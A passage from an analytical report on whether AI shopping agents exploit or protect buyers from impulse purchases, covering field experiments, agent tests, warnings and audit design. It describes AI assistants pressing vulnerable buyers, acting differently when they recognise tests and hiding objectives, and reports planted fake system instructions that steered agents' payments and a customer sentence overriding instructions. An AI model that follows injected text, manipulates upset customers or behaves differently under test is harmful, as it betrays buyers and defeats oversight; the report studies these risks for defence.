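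They also found that booking rates varied widely among people who used the assistant. Customers booked in 43% of journeys where they went back and forth between the assistant and ordinary hotel searches, compared with 18% of journeys where they used only the assistant. The journeys that combined both typically lasted four days and included 150 hotel searches, so these customers were already putting a lot of effort into planning a trip.

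Timing also matters for impulse. On average, Ctrip's customers used the assistant about halfway through their shopping, while orders came near the end. They mostly used it to explore, and asked most often about sights to visit. This suggests that an assistant can be popular without being used when people decide to pay, though the pattern may not hold for cheaper goods such as headphones, which take less planning than a holiday.

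Amazon says its figure for extra sales counts only purchases that would not otherwise have happened. That should make it better than a simple comparison, but its accuracy depends on the company's estimate of what people would have bought anyway. ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $10 billion in sales* (2025) notes that the figure uses a seven-day attribution window. Companies using such a window normally credit a tool with what customers buy in the week after using it, which could include purchases they had already planned.

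### Field experiments in a working shop

A retailer can avoid the problem by deciding at random who gets the assistant. One of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms did this in 2023 and 2024, and *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results of seven experiments. One of the researchers worked for the platform at the time, and two others consulted for it.

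The most relevant experiment involved 44,614 customers who had asked a question before buying. Two-thirds got a language-model chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. About 73 in every 1,000 customers with the chatbot bought something, compared with about 60 in every 1,000 without it. Spending per customer rose by 16.3%. The average order did not grow, so the gain came from more people buying.

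This is good evidence that an AI agent can change whether people buy. It also makes the retailers' figures look inflated. The number of buyers rose by 22%, not 60%, even though the agent was compared with no help, and there was no sign of an increase in order size close to Amazon's 40%. The comparison with the retailers' figures is loose because the shops and models differ.

It is less clear that the chatbot persuaded anyone. A customer who asks whether an adaptor fits a French socket may buy once the question is answered, and will often give up if it isn't. In further tests the chatbot did about as well as human staff. That would give some support to the older correlational finding that grocery shoppers who talked to staff were more likely to buy. The platform did not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot informed customers or pressed them. Newer and less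 active customers responded more to the AI tools, which fits both explanations, because these customers have more to learn and may be easier to sway.

Another of the experiments comes closer to impulse buying because the customers had not asked for anything. The platform sends advertising messages to people's phones, as Calo's doughnut shop did. Its staff had been writing about 2,000 messages for everyone. In the experiment, a language model wrote nearly 2.7 million versions to fit each customer more closely. On the single day that Fang and colleagues analysed, 13.7 million people took part, and roughly 40% of the group assigned to AI messages received them.

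The AI messages raised purchases by 3%, which is about 48 more buyers per million people, because only about 1,600 per million bought anything without them. The increase in total spending was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment changed the wording of the messages but did not test timing them for each person's weakest moment.

Customers did not appear to regret these purchases. Among people who bought after the AI-written messages, the share of orders returned within a year was 11.4% lower than in the comparison group. Returns did not change significantly after the chatbot conversations, and ratings may have improved slightly. If the AI had mainly been exploiting lapses of judgement, returns should have risen.

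But an average can hide regret among the extra buyers, who matter most here. Suppose 10% of the chatbot experiment's ordinary buyers returned their orders, and the 13 extra buyers in every 1,000 customers were twice as likely to do so. The overall return rate would rise only from 10% to just under 12%. With about 3,100 buyers in the experiment, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Half of the buyers spent less than $19, so some may not have bothered to return a disappointing order.

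## Whether an agent can protect a buyer from impulse

A person who regrets buying things late at night could give a buyer's agent a shopping list and a budget in the morning, then leave the shopping to it. The agent doesn't get hungry, lonely or excited, so a countdown timer can't exploit those feelings. An agent could also let the buyer decide but make them wait, hold them to a spending limit, ask a question before payment or warn them about manipulation.

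Researchers have tested delegation far more than pauses, though mostly by watching which product an agent picks.

### How well agents keep to a budget

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a simulated shop called ACES. An agent sees a page with eight products of the same type, such as eight mousepads with details taken from Amazon, and has to pick one. The researchers randomly change the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how much each affects the choice.

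In one group of tests, researchers told the agent to stay within a budget or to buy a particular colour or brand, and only one product on the page fitted. Older models made mistakes, but Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, almost never did. These models can therefore follow a simple rule that a buyer set in a calm moment. They were less reliable without such a rule. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than its otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in about 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%.

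What users say about themselves can also change an agent's choices. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, used ABxLab, a system that alters a shop's web pages before the agent sees them. Across more than 80,000 trials, 17 models chose between two products. For six models, the researchers added a sentence about the user. Telling the agent that the user was on a tight budget made price dominate the choice, and telling it that the user distrusted experts removed nearly all the effect of expert endorsements.

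Cherep and colleagues compare these preferences to switches. A switch works well for someone who wants a strict spending limit, but less well for someone who mentions being careful with money and ends up with the cheapest shoes in the shop, which wear out in a month.

### Why a low-stock message does little to an agent

In ACES, Allouah and colleagues labelled some products as nearly sold out. They estimate that if Gemini 2.5 Flash would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the label lowers that to about 7%. The other two models showed no clear response. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop would raise the same 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

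In *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Sabbah and Acar (2026) report testing eight kinds of promotion on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models the way they influence people. Scarcity messages and struck-through prices had inconsistent or negative effects. *When the Customer Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the research by the trade body Global Retail Alliance, reports that the models made more than 16,000 choices and that in some categories GPT-5 avoided products with a scarcity badge.

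A more precise measure is how much extra an agent will pay for a product because of a sales message. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two closely matched products and added a sentence to the description of one. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and converts them into dollars for a $130 pair of headphones.

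| Sentence added to one product | Extra price it offset | On a $130 pair |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | $2 |
| A neutral sentence | 2.0% | $3 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | $26 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | $28 |

The low-stock message had no more effect than a neutral sentence. Across the six models that engaged with the task, it never offset more than 2% of the price, and Claude Sonnet mostly avoided the product that carried it. Buecheler and colleagues tested only one wording, so a more alarming message might have a stronger effect. But the three studies used different shops and wordings, and none found that scarcity reliably made agents more likely to choose a product.

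Sellers can use other claims to influence agents. GPT-4o would have accepted a $26 higher price because of one sentence about audio experts, which any seller could write. The effect varied by model, and the same sentence offset only 1.6% of the price for Claude Sonnet. An agent may therefore spare its user the pressure of a false deadline but still pay too much because of a claim it can't check.

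It is less clear whether agents are easier to influence than people. Cherep and colleagues conclude that they are, after comparing the models with 30 people who each made 50 choices between the same products. Nudges such as "best seller" or "available only for the next hour" made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The effect on Claude Sonnet 4 was 37 points, but nine of the 17 models responded less than people did.

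The effects were much larger, up to 62 points, when both products had the same price and rating. People did not take that version of the test. An agent with no other reason to prefer either product may follow a nudge without leaving its user worse off.

In *Agentic Marketing*, Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026) registered an experiment that should allow a better comparison. In it, 200 people and several AI models choose between pairs of lotteries in which one is plainly worse. In half of the choices, the worse lottery comes with marketing. Choosing the worse lottery is a mistake, whatever the chooser's tastes.

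### Agents that had to buy something

Agents in these experiments were asked to choose between products, and in ACES they were explicitly told to select one to purchase. The results are therefore evidence about what an agent buys once somebody has decided to buy. They don't show whether a sales message could persuade an agent to buy something its user doesn't need, which would be the closest equivalent of an impulse purchase.

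A little evidence suggests that agents are too ready to buy. Buecheler and colleagues cite a test in which language models tried to predict shoppers' next actions in 31,865 real shopping sessions. The models tended to predict more purchases than the shoppers made. Most people who visit an online shop leave without buying, so a model that assumes every visitor came to buy would overestimate purchases. The test measured prediction, though, and an agent spending real money might behave differently.

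How well an agent protects a buyer from impulse probably depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. An agent told to buy coffee, bread and detergent for under $30 has little room to add anything. An agent asked whether there is anything good in the sale has to decide what counts as good, and it may not treat "nothing today" as a possible answer.

### Weaknesses that a shopper might not share

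Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran a simulated market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants or contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third.

This resembles impulse, but it seems to happen because the agent stops comparing once an offer meets the request. Stopping early saves time and does no harm if the later offers are no better, but it rewards the business that answers fastest, even if another would have been cheaper. The customers' total benefit also fell when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

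Bansal and colleagues also planted manipulative text in the descriptions of some businesses. One restaurant warned customers that they risked food poisoning at its competitors. Another included a fake system instruction telling agents always to choose it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected, but fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the business that used them. A hungry person might believe the food-poisoning warning but would probably be confused by the fake instruction.

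Web pages built to manipulate people can also manipulate agents. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tests this by comparing each manipulative page with a copy that lacks the dark pattern, and has every agent try each task ten times. It records separately whether the agent finished the task and whether the dark pattern worked. An agent can buy the right headphones but leave a pre-ticked $12 insurance policy in the basket, and a test that checked only for the headphones would count that as a success.

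More capable agents are not necessarily safer. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), BrowserUse completed 76% of tasks on clean pages, the best result, and Skyvern completed 72%. These two agents were also the most susceptible to dark patterns, especially pop-ups and forced steps that blocked the task. Two agents that completed only 31% of tasks seemed the least susceptible. An agent that puts finishing the task first will click whatever lets it continue, much as a tired person does. Less capable agents may avoid some traps only because they get stuck.

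Obstruction was also among the designs that worked best on people, so delegating to an agent removes less of the danger than the results on scarcity suggest. The details also become outdated quickly. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Allouah and colleagues found that one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from products on the bottom row of the page to those on the top row.

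### When the urge comes before the instruction

Delegating a purchase to an agent protects people from impulse only if they give the instruction before they feel the urge. If a woman argues with her manager and then tells her agent to order $300 headphones, she has already made the impulsive decision. The agent doesn't feel the urge, but that doesn't help her because it follows her instruction.

An agent may even make the purchase more likely. Without one, she would have to find the headphones, compare a few shops, and perhaps get up to fetch her card, and she might change her mind at any of these points. An agent can reduce all of that to one sentence and an approval. Experience with one-click buying suggests that removing even much less friction than this increases spending.

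Saving a buyer money can also leave her worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a case in which an AI shopping agent lowers the prices on a shopping platform. If eye-catching details do not distort consumers' choices, every consumer is at least as well off, because they can make the same purchase for no more money.

That reasoning fails for a buyer with present bias. Suppose an item costs $40 and gives $25 of enjoyment, and the buyer counts anything felt later at 0.7 of its value. The cost is felt later, so it counts as $28, and the buyer refuses the item even in the moment. If the agent finds the item for $34, the cost counts as $23.80, which is less than $25, and the buyer accepts. By the buyer's own calm judgement, the bargain has left them $9 worse off, because they paid $34 for $25 worth of enjoyment.

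A buyer's agent that suggests purchases can also cause the urge to buy, as Muse might with its unrequested grocery lists. Delegation is therefore safest when a person decides what they need, tells the agent, and doesn't hear from it again until the parcel arrives.

### Waiting and deciding in advance

Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that designers have been too quick to treat every delay as a fault. They describe four uses for deliberate friction: helping people control themselves, interrupting habits, prompting people to act, and allowing for things that efficiency would remove, such as a chat at a slow supermarket checkout.

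Two of these uses matter for an AI agent that handles purchases. Waiting periods and limits on what a person can do are meant to help with self-control. An "Are you sure?" box is better suited to interrupting a habit. It may catch someone who clicked without looking, but it gives someone who badly wants the jacket no new reason to stop. Chen and Schmidt offer a way of thinking about friction but do not test whether it changes what people buy.

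The original present-bias example shows that a wait alone can also fail. If the agent tells that buyer to ask again tomorrow, the buyer will then weigh the same $30 of immediate enjoyment against the same $28 and buy the item.

Waiting helps if the urge came from a hot state such as hunger. Someone who orders a snack box while hungry would refuse it after dinner, so an hour's wait might be enough.

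To counter present bias, the person has to decide before the item is within reach. The agent could ask on Friday whether it should place the order on Saturday. On Friday the enjoyment is also in the future and counts as only $21, so the person would say no. The agent would have to treat that answer as final and not ask again on Saturday. A spending limit works for the same reason, because people set it while both the pleasure and the cost are in the future.

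The simple model predicts this, but real shoppers get some of their pleasure from placing the order. Evidence from actual spending would be better, but no public trial appears to have measured purchases after an AI agent made people wait. The best purchase data come from the studies of one-click buying and replacement cards, where friction changed for other reasons.

Those results suggest that an extra step can matter, but not every step does. In Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, asking people to confirm their choice did not reduce mistakes. Sin and colleagues had mixed results with tasks meant to cool people's urge to buy. In Moser and colleagues' study, shoppers said they wanted waiting periods and spending limits but did not try them out.

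A question before payment might do more to prevent impulse purchases if it reminded buyers of something they had forgotten. For example, the agent could say "This would take you to $125 this week, and you set a limit of $60" instead of "Confirm $80?", which only repeats what is already on the screen. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

### Warnings in the middle of a conversation

A warning can be useful when someone else is creating the pressure. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a program that monitors a person's conversation with a chatbot and interrupts when it detects manipulation. The program appears beside the chat as a cartoon dog that barks, names the suspected tactic and asks the person to reconsider the exchange.

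The researchers divided 150 Americans into five groups of 30 and had each person plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot. They had scripted the chatbot to use a dark pattern at ten points. At one point it enthusiastically recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, and at others it flattered the user or slipped in a topic they had not raised. The researchers counted how often people followed its suggestions at these points.

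| Protection | Followed the chatbot's suggestion |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings made a statistically significant difference compared with no protection. Half of the people without protection (15 of 30) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warnings (4 of 30).

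The written replies were meant to make people think harder, but they may have failed because there were so many of them. According to the paper's figures, people in that group had to answer about 13 warnings in 28 chatbot messages, and they could continue by typing anything. But the difference between the two kinds of warning could easily be due to chance, as could the differences between the briefings and either kind. The experiment gives no reason to prefer the more demanding warning, but it doesn't establish that the easier one is better.

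People seldom noticed the manipulation even when they resisted it. They could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the scripted dark patterns. The group with dismissable warnings flagged hardly more than the group without protection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues take this as a sign that recognising manipulation and resisting it are separate things. People may instead have seen no point in flagging a message they had already been warned about.

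The result is more encouraging than those for labels, which hardly changed what people did. One difference is that each warning came just before a decision and referred to the message the person had just read. But about a third of the warnings followed messages that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative, and people who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. The main result also doesn't show whether the warnings improved people's judgement or made them generally reluctant to accept suggestions.

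Nobody in the experiment spent money, and some of the choices had nothing to do with buying. The dog also monitors only the chatbot, so it has nothing to flag when a user arrives with an urge to buy and a neutral agent makes the purchase.

### A rule set on Sunday and a request on Friday

Suppose a man who often buys clothes at night tells his agent on Sunday that it may spend up to $60 a week on clothes. If he asks for more, it must wait until nine the next morning. At 11:40 p.m. on Friday, he asks it to order an $80 jacket. The shop says the price will return to $100 at midnight.

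An agent should normally follow the later of two instructions. Someone who asks for a blue shirt on Sunday and a green one on Friday wants the green one. But the man made his rule for evenings like this. He expected to ask for something over the limit, and he told the agent what to do when that happened. The rule is useless if the agent drops it as soon as he asks.

His judgement on Sunday isn't necessarily better than his judgement on Friday, though. He may have set the limit out of guilt over a credit-card bill, and guilt is also a hot state. He may also know something on Friday that he didn't know on Sunday, such as that his only coat has torn and he is travelling at six in the morning. The agent could ask whether anything has changed, but a person who badly wants a jacket can usually find a reason to say yes.

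Waiting until morning costs him $20 if he still wants the jacket, and saves him $25 if he would have regretted buying it because it is worth only $55 to him. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile if there is more than a 44% chance that he will change his mind. That is a high threshold for an ordinary shopper, but perhaps not for someone who regrets half of what he buys at night.

The calculation also depends on the deadline being real. Some of the "24-hour" prices in Wayfair's flash sale were still available afterwards. If the jacket will also cost $80 on Saturday, he loses almost nothing by waiting. An agent could check what the shop charged last week, which would be more useful than placing the order quickly.

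In this case the agent should wait until nine, because the man chose both the limit and the delay, and the most he can lose is $20 and a night's anticipation. The agent could also show him each Sunday what it had held back and let him change the rule. Over a few weeks, his later opinions would show whether the rule was too strict. If he had only said on Sunday that he ought to spend less on clothes, the agent should remind him of that and then do as he asks.

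### Overrides, paternalism and the cost of selling less

A buyer who wants to break his own spending rule could try to persuade the agent to ignore it. Maier and colleagues found that one sentence from a customer was usually enough to make a model ignore its instructions about sponsors. That helps a customer facing a biased agent, but a spending rule that exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions might be just as easy to override. No public experiment appears to have tested what an agent does when the same person gives it conflicting instructions in different moods.

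The limit would be firmer if the payment system enforced it. Bansal and colleagues describe a Google protocol for payments by agents, in which digitally signed "mandates" authorise transactions. A mandate that allowed $60 a week for clothes could hold even if the agent agreed to exceed it. The man could still buy the jacket himself in the shop's own app, but the rule would still be useful because he would have to do the work that the agent normally saves him, and some people will decide not to bother.

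An override that is too hard to use gets in the way when someone needs to replace a broken boiler or has changed their mind for good reasons. People who find the agent obstructive will also stop using it and lose its protection.

Rules that people set for themselves largely avoid the charge of paternalism, which is more serious when an agent decides on its own that somebody is too upset to shop. To do that, the agent would have to read people's moods just as an exploitative agent does, and it would make the same errors. The agent in the earlier example was wrong about 95 of the 125 customers it picked out. A seller loses little by making those 95 an unnecessary offer, but a protective agent would delay 95 people who knew what they wanted, and some of them would find it insulting.

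The operator's incentives are a bigger obstacle. A company that earns a commission on each sale loses money whenever a pause prevents a purchase, even one the buyer would have regretted, unless the buyer would have returned the item. A company that charges a subscription has less reason to push sales, but it may still want people to use the agent often.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues deal with this by keeping the monitor separate from the chatbot, so that a company with no stake in the sale could run it. They hosted the prototype's monitor themselves, but chose a type of model that could eventually run on the user's own device. Someone would still have to pay for the monitor, and buyers might not pay much for a program that interrupts their shopping, even if they would be better off with it.

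The need to win consumers' trust may give operators some reason to offer spending limits anyway. Global Retail Alliance reports that only 10% of consumers are willing to let agents operate independently. A company could win over some of the others with a limit that the agent can't exceed. The company would probably leave the limit off by default, so the people most likely to use it would be those who already plan their spending.

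## How an audit could detect the exploitation of impulse

A customer who gets an offer late at night sees only their own conversation, so they can't tell whether the agent would have made the same offer at noon or to somebody in a better mood. An auditor can find out by comparing many conversations or by obtaining the operator's records. An audit here means a planned test or inspection of how a system treats buyers, done by someone other than the operator's sales staff.

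An auditor might look for paid promotion, unequal treatment of products, or harder selling when the buyer is vulnerable. A system can do any of these without the others. A labelled ad below a ChatGPT answer is paid promotion, even if the answer treats every brand alike. An assistant that favors famous brands treats products unequally, even if nobody pays for it. A retailer's assistant could promote the retailer's own shoes more aggressively to customers who sound upset, without any sponsor.

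Only stronger offers to vulnerable buyers come close to exploiting impulse, and even these exploit it only if the buyers end up worse off by their own judgement. An auditor therefore needs evidence of both what the agent does and how buyers feel later, which no single method provides.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted test buyers | Whether the agent treats an upset buyer differently from a calm one | Regret, since a script has none |
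| Comparing product descriptions | Whether sponsored products get warmer wording | Whether the wording depends on the buyer's state |
| Reading system prompts and training objectives | What the company told or trained the agent to do | What the agent does with real customers |
| Randomly withholding a promotion | How many extra purchases the promotion causes, and how many of them buyers undo | Which words or signals caused them |
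| Records of returns, cancellations and complaints | Which purchases buyers undid or objected to | Whether the agent caused them |

### Testing the agent from outside

A test buyer is a person or program that poses as a customer and follows a script. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes using AI agents as test buyers. The researchers give each agent a fixed persona based on survey data, then compare that persona with a version that differs in one attribute. Any oddity in how the AI plays the persona should affect both versions and mostly cancel out.

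People can also probe an agent without a script. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 auditors tried to make conversational shopping agents fail. With AI help, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, although the auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. This approach is good for discovering tactics that nobody had thought of, but it doesn't measure how often customers encounter them, because the auditors were trying to cause failures.

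The flat wording that Salvi and colleagues found for unsponsored books suggests that an audit could also examine product descriptions. *TourMart* (2026) measures whether commission-driven messages change what travellers accept. It compares two runs of a travel assistant with the same package and traveller, and treats the gap in acceptance as the amount of steering. In one test, where a language model read the messages in the traveller's place, the gap was 7.69 percentage points.

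*TourMart* also checks for faults that could be mistaken for steering or hide it. One model refused or hedged in 55.9% of its messages, and another leaked internal codes in more than 80%. An auditor who counted only sales could not tell whether a low figure came from an honest assistant or a broken one.

### Instructions and training objectives

A system prompt instructing an agent to press upset customers would be strong evidence of intent. But agents don't always follow instructions. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues scripted a chatbot to use dark patterns, human coders found the intended pattern in 88% of the scripted turns and a dark pattern in 2% of the turns meant to be neutral.

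If the agent learned to exploit impulse in training, its prompt may contain no sign of it. The auditor would then need to know what the developers rewarded, and whether an order still counted as a success after the shopper returned it.

The exploitation of impulse may be very hard to detect from outside. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which two teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send the model messages did not.

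### What withheld promotions and returns can show

A company can measure regret much better than an outsider can. It could let the agent make an offer to a random half of the customers who would normally get it and withhold it from the rest. Suppose the results looked like this.

| | Customers | Purchases | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent makes the offer | 100,000 | 1,200 | 160 |
| Agent withholds the offer | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

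The offer added 200 purchases and 60 returns, so about 30% of the extra purchases were returned. This assumes that the offer didn't make the other 1,000 buyers any more likely to return things. The effect is easy to miss in the overall return rate, which rises only from 10% to about 13%.

The auditor could then run the comparison separately for noon and for late at night. If buyers returned the extra purchases made late at night far more often than those made at noon, that would be good evidence that the late offers catch buyers during lapses of judgement. It would be better evidence than any transcript because it comes from what buyers did afterwards.

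Return records are much weaker evidence without the random withholding. People who shop late at night may buy more clothes, which often don't fit, so a high return rate at night might not reflect impulse buying. Complaints are an even weaker test for well-timed offers, because customers can complain only about what they notice. *Fortnite* players noticed wrongful charges and complained about them, but customers may not notice that an offer was timed.

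### A test with calm, hurried and upset buyers

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a shop's assistant presses harder on people who are upset or in a hurry. Its staff write several hundred ordinary requests, such as one for headphones under $150, and make three versions of each. In the calm version, the buyer has just got home from a normal day at work. In the upset version, the day was humiliating, and in the hurried version, the buyer has to leave in five minutes. The staff run each version with sponsorship switched on and again with it off. After the assistant's first answer, every buyer replies that they would rather wait until payday.

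The three remarks should be about the same length, and nothing else should differ. In Wu and colleagues' flight tests, by contrast, the poorer travellers also had emergencies.

The auditor counts unsolicited offers and urgent wording, and defines both before the test begins. An offer is unsolicited if the buyer did not ask for it, and this includes a renewed pitch after the buyer has said they will wait. Urgent wording is any reason to buy now that is unrelated to the buyer's own deadline. A hurried buyer may well want to know which headphones can arrive tomorrow, so the auditor should not count that information as urgent wording.

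Here are invented results for the calm and upset buyers.

| Conversations with an unsolicited offer | Calm | Upset | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship off | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Sponsorship on | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

Sponsorship doubles the offers made to calm buyers, which is paid promotion. Without sponsorship, upset buyers get slightly more offers than calm ones, perhaps because the model suggests purchases to cheer them up. The important finding is that this gap is 8 points larger with sponsorship.

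To decide how many conversations to run, the auditor can use a standard formula for comparing two percentages:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*n* is the number of conversations in each group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 0.20 and 0.30. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, the second is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, and the squared gap is 0.01. So *n* is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

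The four groups in the table would therefore need about 1,160 conversations, and adding hurried buyers would bring the total to about 1,740. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 20% to 25%, would take many more conversations, about 1,090 per group.

Showing that sponsorship makes the rise larger is also harder than showing the rise itself, because the auditor must compare two differences, and chance affects all four percentages. With the figures above, the auditor needs about 690 conversations per group, or nearly 2,800 in total. An auditor who plans for 290 could show that upset buyers get more offers but would probably fail to link this to the sponsor.

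The formula also assumes that each conversation is a separate piece of evidence. If the agent answers one request in much the same way every time, the auditor learns less from ten repeats of it than from ten different requests. Some repeats are still necessary, because answers can vary so much that a single screenshot of a biased one is weak evidence. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real product questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared only 18% of the products named in either. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the same phone can appear under two names.

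An auditor may gain more from collecting more conversations than from getting deeper access to the model. Goyal and colleagues simulated an audit that estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people, and found that the amount of data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. They used small, simple models, so the result may not hold for a shopping agent.

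An outsider usually can't switch sponsorship off. Researchers could compare ChatGPT's free plan with a paid plan that has no ads, but the plans may differ in other ways, such as which model answers.

### How measurement errors can hide the problem

Reading 2,800 conversations takes a long time, so auditors often have a language model do the counting, but this can go badly wrong. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the flight tests from the published description, they made three errors that produced no warning, and each moved a result by tens of percentage points.

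First, they set the limit on the judging model's answer length too low. The model used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the program recorded the result as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original study implied about 65%.

Several of the tested models also put their reply in a data field the program didn't read. The program stored these replies as empty and never judged them, which lowered the count of interruptions.

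Because of the last error, the judging model read the tested model's private reasoning as well as its reply. The reasoning repeated the heading "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judging model counted this as disclosure to the customer. The rate of failure to disclose sponsorship therefore appeared to be 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

All three errors made the models look better behaved than they were. A company that got such figures from an audit of its own assistant would have little reason to look for a mistake. Maier and colleagues noticed the errors only because they could compare their figures with published results, which don't exist for the first audit of a new product.

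Their program worked after these fixes, but the three models that judged the same 1,000 replies still disagreed. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| What the judge had to decide | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model bring up the sponsored flight? | 43% | 47% | 42% | 0.78 to 0.84 |
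| Did it describe that flight more favourably? | 33% | 45% | 23% | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| Did it conceal the price? | 6% | 18% | 8% | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| Did it conceal the sponsorship? | 5% | 34% | 33% | 0.14 to 0.56 |

The judges agreed well about whether the model mentioned the sponsored flight, but poorly about whether it concealed the sponsorship. The similar totals from two of the judges, 34% and 33%, are misleading, because their kappa of 0.56 implies that they disagreed about roughly one reply in five.

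This suggests that, in the worked design, counting unsolicited offers will be more reliable than counting urgent wording, because judging urgency takes more interpretation. If a judge catches 80% of the conversations with urgent wording and wrongly flags 10% of the others, true rates of 20% and 30% would appear as 24% and 31%. The gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 7, and the auditor would need about 635 conversations per group instead of 290.

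It would be worse if the judge made different errors for different buyers. A judge that misclassified sympathy as sales pressure would flag more replies to upset buyers, and the audit would show a gap that doesn't exist. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions from every group. Poonsiriwong and colleagues similarly compared the errors of their live manipulation detector across their groups and found no significant difference.

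### DarkBench and automatic detectors

Ready-made tests would save auditors a lot of work. The best known for chatbots is *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. Language models judged the replies and found a dark pattern in 48% of them, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Because the prompts were designed to provoke dark patterns, these figures don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. All 14 models are also now old.

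DarkBench would also miss nearly everything in the worked design. The closest of its six categories is brand bias, which means favouring the developer's products, as when a chatbot ranks itself above its rivals. None covers false deadlines or repeated offers. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that assistants built to sell subscriptions might use other tactics, such as shaming people who refuse. They also could not test the private system prompts that companies use in their products, which is where a shop would put its sales instructions.

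Three people rated 1,680 examples to check the judge models. The models agreed with them nearly perfectly on harmful content but only moderately on brand bias, with kappas between 0.44 and 0.49. Google's Gemini also rated the brand bias of Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did, so an auditor should avoid using a judge from the company under test.

Other detectors have had mixed results. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) tested how well models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 recognise manipulative text. The models scored between 65.2% and 89.7%, and were consistently weak on text that undermines a person's autonomy, which is probably the category closest to exploiting an impulse. Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative framing in their shopping conversations with "moderate accuracy". Newer models may do better. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*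 (2026) studies manipulation that specifically targets a user's vulnerability.

Even a better detector would miss some exploitation if it read one conversation at a time. If an agent tells a customer that she has earned the shoes, the remark looks like an ordinary compliment. An auditor would have to compare conversations to find that the agent says it only to people who have had a bad day.

### Memory, changing models and recognised tests

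Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the ChatGPT and Gemini websites each question in a fresh browser profile, without logging in. This keeps earlier conversations from affecting the answers, but it can't test an agent that remembers what a customer said days earlier. To test such an agent, each test buyer would need an account with days or weeks of history. An audit with 290 conversations per group would then need 290 accounts per group, which would be far more expensive. Real customers could volunteer their own histories instead, but there would be no calm version of the same person to compare them with.

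Companies also change their models without changing the names. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the sponsored flight 45% of the time, whereas the original study implied about 71%. They suspect that OpenAI had updated the model in between. An auditor who tested calm buyers in March and upset ones in April could mistake an update for an effect of mood, so the audit should test all groups at the same time.

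An audit through the API, the connection that developers use, may reveal little about what shoppers see, although it is easier to automate and lets the auditor specify the model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to the consumer version and the API a fraction of a second apart, and the websites cited in the two answers overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

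Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. A test buyer with a new account, tidy messages and no past purchases would be fairly easy to spot. Auditors could give the accounts a plausible history and have some of them buy and return products.

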